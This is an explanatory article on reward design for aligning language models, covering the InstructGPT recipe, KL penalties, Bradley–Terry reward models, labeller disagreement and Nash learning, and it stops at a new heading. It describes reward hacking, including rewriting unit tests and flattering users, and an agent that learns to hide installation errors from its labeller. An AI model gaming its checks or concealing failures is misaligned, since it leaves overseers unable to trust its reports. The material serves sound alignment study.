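# Reward design for aligning language models: human feedback, proxy rewards and how they fail

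## What a reward is, and why language models are trained on a proxy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in stages. During pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. During supervised fine-tuning, they continue this training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a good answer written by a person. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical score, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This score is the reward, and reward design means deciding how to compute it.

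A pretrained model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question on a web page may be four more questions. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Fine-tuning on written answers narrows the difference, but only where someone can write the answer. Training with a reward requires less of people, who only need to recognise good work.

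### One step of training

To train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, OpenAI repeatedly drew a prompt from about 31,000 that customers had typed into its test interface. The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. It generated a response by sampling one token at a time, so the same prompt could produce different responses. A reward model, a separate neural network trained to predict human preferences, then scored the prompt and response together with a single number. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compared that number with an estimate of the policy's expected score. It made the response's tokens more probable if the score was above the estimate and less probable if it was below.

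The reward is a number, and it is the only information the training algorithm receives about an answer's quality. If a correct answer and a merely convincing one both score 2.1, the algorithm has no basis for favoring the correct one.

Left alone, this loop pushes the policy towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the reward model's own training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore charged a price for moving. They kept a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the reference model, and maximised the expected reward minus a penalty:

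$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the price. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;=\; \sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

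For each response drawn from the policy, take the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The penalty is the average logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every response and positive otherwise. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the software estimates the penalty from the responses sampled from the policy.

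To see the trade-off between reward and divergence, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A scores 1 and B scores 0. When $\beta$ is 1, a policy that always answers A gains 0.5 in expected reward over the reference model but incurs a divergence penalty of ln 2, about 0.69, so it does worse overall. The best policy answers A 73 per cent of the time, gaining 0.23 in reward with a penalty of 0.11. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy answers A 88 per cent of the time.

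The divergence rises much more when a policy adopts responses that the reference model rarely gives than when it drops common ones. Dropping B altogether produced a divergence of only 0.69, whereas always giving a response to which the reference model assigns a one-in-a-million chance would produce 13.8. The divergence also takes no account of what the responses say. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, point out that it adds up all changes in probability regardless of their direction, so a policy can adopt a more flattering tone with little increase in divergence.

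Ouyang and colleagues also used some ordinary next-token training for the final InstructGPT models, because reward training alone had made the model worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation.

### Why the score is a stand-in

A program can check who won a game of chess, but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) showed that even goals that look simple can be specified incorrectly.

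Their example was CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent they trained steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

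The learning algorithm worked correctly. Points for targets are a shaping reward, which is partial credit that makes a distant goal easier to learn, and DeepMind (2020) explained the circling as a change in the best strategy. Partial credit can cause such a change unless it is potential-based. Potential-based credit assigns a value to each position and rewards only the change in that value, so a boat that returns to its starting point receives no net credit, ignoring discounting.

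In CoastRunners, a designer could reward the finishing place instead. Ouyang and colleagues had no such fix, because they wanted outputs that were helpful, honest and harmless, and for each of these they could only measure something narrower. Measuring honesty would have required comparing an output with what the model believes, which nobody can read off, so they counted invented facts and used a public set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. For harmlessness, they first asked the contractors who labelled outputs whether a response was potentially harmful. This required too much guessing about how someone would later use the text, so they asked about specific things instead, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. They measured helpfulness mainly by which response a labeller preferred, but the labeller had usually not written the prompt and could misread what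 its author wanted. Labellers also put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

The intended objective is what the designers want from the model. Nobody can measure it directly, so training uses a measurable score called the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues write the intended objective as $r^{*}(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde r(x,y)$. They call a reward misspecified if $\tilde r$ does not rank responses in the same order as $r^{*}$, and they call the difference $r^{*}-\tilde r$ the proxy gap. Ranking is the sounder test because comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant (Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written answers averaged zero), and the difference between two rewards means little until both are on the same scale.

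Reward hacking is getting a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the intended objective. A proxy can be flawed without being hacked, and OpenAI has conceded that training on imperfect but measurable proxies often works well. Hacking starts when optimisation makes a model more likely to produce responses that score higher but serve people worse. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the proxy reward keeps rising during training while a more trusted measure of quality falls.

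*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, no useful proxy is guaranteed to stay aligned with the objective however much it is optimised. If a policy may assign any probabilities to actions, two reward functions can be "unhackable" with respect to each other only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. Useful unhackable pairs always exist if policies are limited to deterministic ones or to a finite set of probabilistic ones. How far a designer can trust a proxy therefore depends on which policies training can reach. The KL penalty also restricts those policies, but it leaves a continuous range of them around the reference model, and the guarantee that useful pairs exist does not cover that case.

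### From backflips to InstructGPT

The post about the boat suggested human feedback as one possible remedy, and said that a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling. It also said that a reward extrapolated by a neural network could contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. Within a year there was evidence that human feedback could work, and that something close to this problem could occur.

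In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Viewers picked the better clip, called a tie or skipped the pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. A network learned a reward that would explain the viewers' choices, while the agent trained on the network's predicted rewards and viewers compared new clips of its behaviour. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula.

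On standard robotics tasks, the experimenters hid the true reward from the agent. After 700 comparisons, it performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning did using the true reward. The agent did less well on Atari games. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. How little human feedback the method needed mattered as much as its scores. People gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward provided feedback on the rest.

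A learned reward can fail if it is not updated during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips had not shown the situations the agent later reached. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

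Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) then applied learned rewards to language models, training them to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues adopted their method for InstructGPT and extended it to almost anything customers might type. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and labellers ranked between four and nine responses for each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from the pairs within each ranking. Most of the ranked responses came from models at the supervised stage, and the rest came from policies already in reward training. The feedback was therefore less up to date than the Pong result suggests it should be, which makes the method more dependent on the KL penalty.

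Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 against 41 per cent). The preference figures need careful reading because the main judges came from the same team that had supplied the training data. A second group of labellers, who had not supplied any training data, favoured InstructGPT about as often, though Ouyang and colleagues hired them through the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values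 at large.

### Where rewards come from, and how to sort them

Human judgement is now one of several sources of reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines many people's differing judgements into a single learned score. A language model can replace the human labellers by grading or comparing responses. This AI judge is easier to scale, but a policy can exploit whatever it misses. A program can also score responses, by running unit tests on code or comparing an answer with a known one. These verifiable rewards are objective about what they check, but they often check only the final result, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a correct answer with a sound derivation.

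Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, sort rewards by how designers build and express them, along four contrasts:

- Rule-based or learned: a person writes down the criterion, or a network infers it from data.
- Numerical or verbal: the evaluator puts out a score, or a critique in words.
- Explicit or implicit: a separate function computes the reward, or the policy's own probabilities, set against the reference model's, imply one. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model, is the main implicit case.
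- General or fine-grained: one reward covers the whole response, or separate rewards go to tokens, steps or qualities such as safety and factual accuracy.

The points in CoastRunners are rule-based, numerical, explicit and fine-grained, since players earn them target by target. InstructGPT's reward is learned, numerical, explicit and general. Other rewards do not fit neatly into one category. The viewers in Christiano and colleagues' experiments judged whole clips, yet the network assigned a reward to every moment within them. An AI judge with a written list of criteria is a learned evaluator applying rules. Ji and colleagues also describe progress from rules to learned rewards and then to hybrids, which does not fit well with the current use of rule-based programs to score mathematics and code. The journal version, *A survey of progress in LLM alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), instead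 organises the field around four questions: how designers specify rewards mathematically, how they construct them, how rewards interact with the training method, and how to assess them.

### The compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose the proxy compression hypothesis to explain why rewards fail. It has three parts. First, human aims depend on many features of a response (truth, tone, safety and so on), but an evaluator reduces them to a simple score, so responses of very different worth can receive the same one. Second, optimisation drives the policy towards these blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. Third, when developers update the evaluator as the policy changes, the two adapt to each other, which may stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them. Wang and colleagues also distinguish four levels of exploitation and expect policies to progress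 through them as they become more capable.

| Level | What the policy exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that go with high scores | Padding an answer; agreeing with the user |
| Representation | Scoring that ignores how the answer came about | A guess with a made-up derivation |
| Evaluator | Weak points of a particular reward model or AI judge | Phrasing that triggers a judge's approval |
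| Environment | The tests, tools and logs behind the score | Rewriting a unit test so that it passes |

This is a hypothesis, although Wang and colleagues overstate it at one point by calling hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". It predicts that, with a fixed evaluator, hacking should increase with the amount of optimisation and the ability of the policy. For the same amount of optimisation, an evaluator that registers more of what people care about should be hacked less. Exploits should be concentrated among responses that the evaluator scores equally but people would rate differently, so a developer could forecast hacks by looking for such pairs before training. If mutual adaptation works as described, retraining the evaluator on known exploits should often lead to different exploits rather than end the hacking.

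Reducing a response to one score need not lose anything that matters, because one number per response is enough to rank all responses correctly. The intended objective $r^{*}$ is itself a single number in Wang and colleagues' notation. Any loss that matters must therefore come from features that the evaluator fails to register, or from disagreements between people that no single ranking could settle. The Pong agent's failure seems different. Its reward network lacked data from the situations that the agent reached, and newer comparisons fixed this without a richer kind of score. Wang and colleagues can attribute this case to optimisation pressure, which they say drives policies into regions where the proxy extrapolates badly, but a hypothesis that covers both kinds of error is harder to refute. Their definition of compression also has no unit of measurement, so almost any exploit can be called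 compression after the fact. The prediction about the amount of optimisation is easier to check, since experimenters can vary that amount and measure it as KL divergence from the reference model.

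## Learning a reward model from human comparisons

Most learned rewards are trained on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The resulting preference pair leaves out the person's reasons and, in its simplest form, how much better the chosen response was. A single score learned from these pairs can therefore miss something that matters to people because the data left it out.

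### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the distinctions a reward model can learn depend on the source of the losing response, which may come from the current policy, an older version of it or a human writer. For Meta's Llama 2 language models, annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. To make the responses differ, Meta drew them from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. It gathered new comparisons of responses from the latest model before each further round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of responses it has not seen.

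The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the last layer, which outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues did this to a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters. They used only reward models of that size, even for their largest policy, because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Meta started from checkpoints of the chat model itself so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy, since one with less knowledge might favour invented facts.

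To fit the new network, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. They usually take it from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. If $y_w$ is the response that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one that lost, the model gives this choice the probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

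The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores the chosen response 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss. Each pair pushes on the score difference in proportion to the probability the network gave to the response the labeller rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

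Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have produced the same probability and loss. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes no predictions, even if the constant differs between prompts. A poem that scores 1.2 for one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 0.2 for another. The constants don't change which policy is best, because they shift every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

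The difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller will prefer one to the other, so a difference of 3 predicts that labellers will choose the higher-scoring response 95 per cent of the time. A large difference shows that people choose predictably, but they may not care much which response they get.

### Rankings and degrees of preference

A labeller who ranks several responses provides more information than one who compares two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

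$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) \;=\; \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If a third response with a score of −0.8 joins the pair above, the probability of picking the top response first is 0.67, and the probability of picking the middle one next is 0.73. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

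Ouyang and colleagues instead split their rankings into pairs. A ranking of four responses produced six pairs, and a ranking of nine produced 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones) after a single pass, because each response could appear in up to eight separate updates. They then grouped all the pairs from a prompt into the same update and averaged the loss over them. This stopped the overfitting, and the network had to process each response only once.

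Labellers can also grade how strongly they prefer a response. Meta's annotators marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure, and Meta added a margin to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the data grew. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave the reward model a ranking of three responses: edited, chosen, rejected. Unlike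 a preference grade, an edit shows what was wrong with the chosen response.

### How far labellers agree

The labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, and a separate group who had supplied none agreed on 77.3 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had already reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that even people who understand a task in the same way and try to be consistent disagree considerably.

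Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns the tastes of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 per cent of choices in the held-out group and 72.4 per cent in the training groups. This was about as well as the labellers predicted each other, who agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. Better prediction may still be possible. If labellers judged independently and all had the same chance of error on every pair, that agreement rate would mean that each was wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and a perfect reward model would match about 84 per cent of their labels.

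Errors are more likely when the two responses are similar in quality, though. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched 80.7 per cent of the helpfulness labels when annotators had marked the chosen response as significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent when they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure. Annotators also agreed with each other more on distinct pairs. Meta argued that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy, and it filtered out pairs of similar responses before training both Llama 2 and Llama 3. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to get more from each label, including choosing the most informative pairs, giving labellers finer-grained rules and improving their interface.

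All of these measures treat disagreement as noise around a correct answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions behind this view: each response has one true value, each labeller adds a personal bias to that value and chooses the response with the higher total, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for every pair. These assumptions rule out the possibility that a group of labellers consistently wants something different on some subject.

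### What one score makes of disagreement

Suppose 60 per cent of labellers slightly prefer response A and 40 per cent strongly prefer response B. The training loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share, so the fitted model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If A is worth 1 point more than B to each member of the majority and 10 points less to each member of the minority, A is worse by 3.4 points on average. The fitted difference would still be 0.41, even if A were worth 1,000 points less to each member of the minority. Training a policy on this reward can then make it choose A far more often than labellers did. If the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, the optimal policy chooses A 60 per cent of the time when the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, but 98 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1.

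Meta introduced its margin to improve accuracy, but it would also take into account how strongly the minority feels. With no margin for slight preferences and a margin of 1 for strong ones, A's lead in this example falls to 0.03. Raising the margin for strong preferences to 3 puts B ahead by 0.48. This works only if different people mean the same thing by "significantly better", and the designer's choice of margin determines whether A or B comes out ahead.

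In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for students from poor families, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This saves most customers a little reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

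Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of comparisons it would win, averaged over all the other responses. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a network that can represent any scores.

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of comparisons against each of the others. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so B gets the highest score even though most labellers prefer A. Without C, A would score higher than B. A developer who changes how the policy samples responses may therefore reverse the learned order of two responses even if labellers' preferences stay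 the same. Labellers also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. This would take coordination and some knowledge of how others vote, so it seems a greater risk when feedback comes from organised users than when it comes from contractors.

The learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. In general, though, no method that receives only comparisons can always recover that ranking, no matter how many comparisons it gets. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not claim that averages are always the better target. Borda counts give extreme preferences less weight, which harms the students who need grants but also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views.

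Their reply is distributional preference learning, in which the network puts out a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. In one version, it puts out a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss when a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that the fraction inside plays the part of the score difference. A large $s$ marks a response on which hidden context matters. Another version puts out a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

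Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model did not receive information about which criterion each labeller had used. The method still detected this hidden context, since the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

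The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did this for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. The version with fixed score levels did it for 32.1 per cent when they used its mean score, but only 13.4 per cent when they used a very pessimistic score (the lowest 1 per cent of the range), so the gain came from the pessimism. With the pessimistic score, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the ordinary model. These rates describe the scoring of existing answers, not the behaviour of a policy trained on the scores. Pessimism suits cases where disagreement is a sign of danger, but it is less clearly right for the grants, where people disagree because a minority has a greater need. Since the method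 still learns from comparisons alone, its mean score cannot always recover the ranking by average value either.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats the reward as a distribution, and proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model under certain assumptions about the distributions.

### Preferences that go in circles

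Sometimes no set of scores can fit a group's choices. Suppose one third of labellers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-thirds majority.

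Munos and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one to the other, so it can represent the cycle. With no score to maximise, they take the policy's goal from game theory. Two policies each answer the prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing alone. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes. In the example, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

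Earlier work called such a policy a von Neumann winner. A von Neumann winner exists even when preferences form a cycle, unlike an answer that beats every other by majority vote, according to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With a KL penalty added for both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes as the common target of the game-theoretic algorithms it discusses.

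The guarantee holds only for the choices that the preference model predicts, and a policy can exploit errors in those predictions just as it can exploit errors in a score. The game also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. When 60 per cent slightly prefer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to answer A every time. Nash learning removes the assumption that preferences never form cycles, but it doesn't help the students who need the grant. How useful it is to remove that assumption depends on how often real labellers' choices form cycles, and the theoretical argument shows only that they can.

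### Labellers who see only part of the work

The labellers in the grant example had information that the reward model lacked, but labellers can also lack information themselves. When an assistant searches the web or runs software, the person judging the result may see only a summary or a log of its work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what a policy learns from such judgements. In their model, the labeller uses what is visible to form a belief about what happened, then prefers whichever course of events seems better under that belief.

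Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and leaves a log for the labeller. After installing a graphics driver, the agent can skip a second package, try to install it normally, or try while suppressing error messages. A normal attempt that fails leaves an error in the log. If the log contains nothing about the package, the labeller must guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A labeller who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the clean log to the one with an error, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's work looks better than the best policy's work and the labeller overestimates it more.

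A suspicious labeller causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the labeller suspects that the agent skipped the installation. The agent then learns to print a long log to prove that it succeeded, although the labeller would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

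They prove that if the policy that looks best is not in fact best, and the best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the labeller and that comparisons are unlimited, so more labels of the same kind cannot help.

Developers could instead build what the labeller sees and believes into the learning procedure. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated labeller in four versions of their two examples. Ordinary training produced a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected procedure found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the right answer. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs cannot show how the labeller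 values the two cases separately, even if the developers know the labeller's beliefs exactly.

When the feedback is enough to determine the reward, small mistakes about the labeller's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward. But nobody could write those beliefs down in full, because people do not form beliefs about everything that happens on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that people care about, or letting labellers question the policy about what it did. The second option would require a way to get truthful answers from the policy.

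### Whether Bradley–Terry is needed at all

Bradley–Terry is much easier to apply to sports and chatbot leaderboards than to reward modelling, because each competitor appears in many comparisons. One leaderboard compared 130 chatbots in 1.7 million votes, so each chatbot appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one. Sun and colleagues explain that the method can still work because the network predicts scores from features that many responses share, rather than estimating a separate score for each response. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the network's score differences approach the true ones, provided that a single, sufficiently smooth true reward exists.

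They also argue that this is more than a developer needs. A system that samples many responses and keeps the best one only needs to rank them correctly, so any transformation of the reward that preserves the order would do. They therefore propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and uses the classifier's output as the reward.

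Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. Existing reward models served as the gold reward, the more trusted score that stands in for what people want, and supplied the labels with a controlled amount of error. For each test prompt, the trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the gold reward scored that choice. Bradley–Terry did better when less than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better at higher error rates, up to 38 per cent. The rough estimate of 16 per cent for InstructGPT's labellers would fall in the range where the classifier did better. However, the simulated errors scatter around a single true score, so the experiments do not show how either method handles groups with different values.

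In the same simulations, Sun and colleagues compared responses to different prompts, a departure from the standard practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. This improved the reward models, mostly where two responses to the same prompt would have been too similar to tell apart. Such comparisons would also put scores for different prompts on a common scale. It is unclear whether people could make them reliably, since there is no obvious way to choose between a decent poem and a good recipe.

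The argument that only the order of the scores matters is weaker when developers train a policy with a KL penalty. Doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from the reference model. A developer who replaces Bradley–Terry with a classifier therefore has to choose $\beta$ again.

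## Training on the reward, with or without a separate reward model

Once developers have a reward, they need a way to change the policy so that it scores well. Most methods start from the objective used for InstructGPT, here for a single prompt $x$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

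The KL penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score accurately. It also stops the policy from settling on one high-scoring answer, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

### The best policy has a formula

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, just like the expected reward, so the two terms fit under one average:

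$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator gives every response a positive weight, but the weights do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

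In terms of $\pi^{*}$, the objective becomes

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^{*}$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1, the formula gives the first response a probability of $e/(e+1)$, the 73 per cent in the earlier example.

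The formula also shows how well the penalty protects against errors in the reward model. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model becomes as likely as that model's usual answer if its reward is 1.38 higher. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 1.38 means only that about 80 per cent of labellers would prefer the rare response. A moderate error in the reward model can therefore make a very unusual response common if training reaches the optimum.

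### Approaching the optimum with PPO

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because it sums over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating it takes a lot of compute. Developers instead improve the policy by trial and error.

In PPO, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and each response's score is its reward minus the KL penalty, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Another network, the value model, predicts this score from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The difference between the actual and predicted results, called the advantage, determines whether a token becomes more or less probable. PPO usually reuses a batch for several updates, so it also computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues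 (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that subtracting the prediction makes the updates less noisy and that clipping makes training more stable by limiting their size.

This arrangement needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using human comparisons to train the reward model, which is then used to train both the policy and the value model.

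### Removing the reward model

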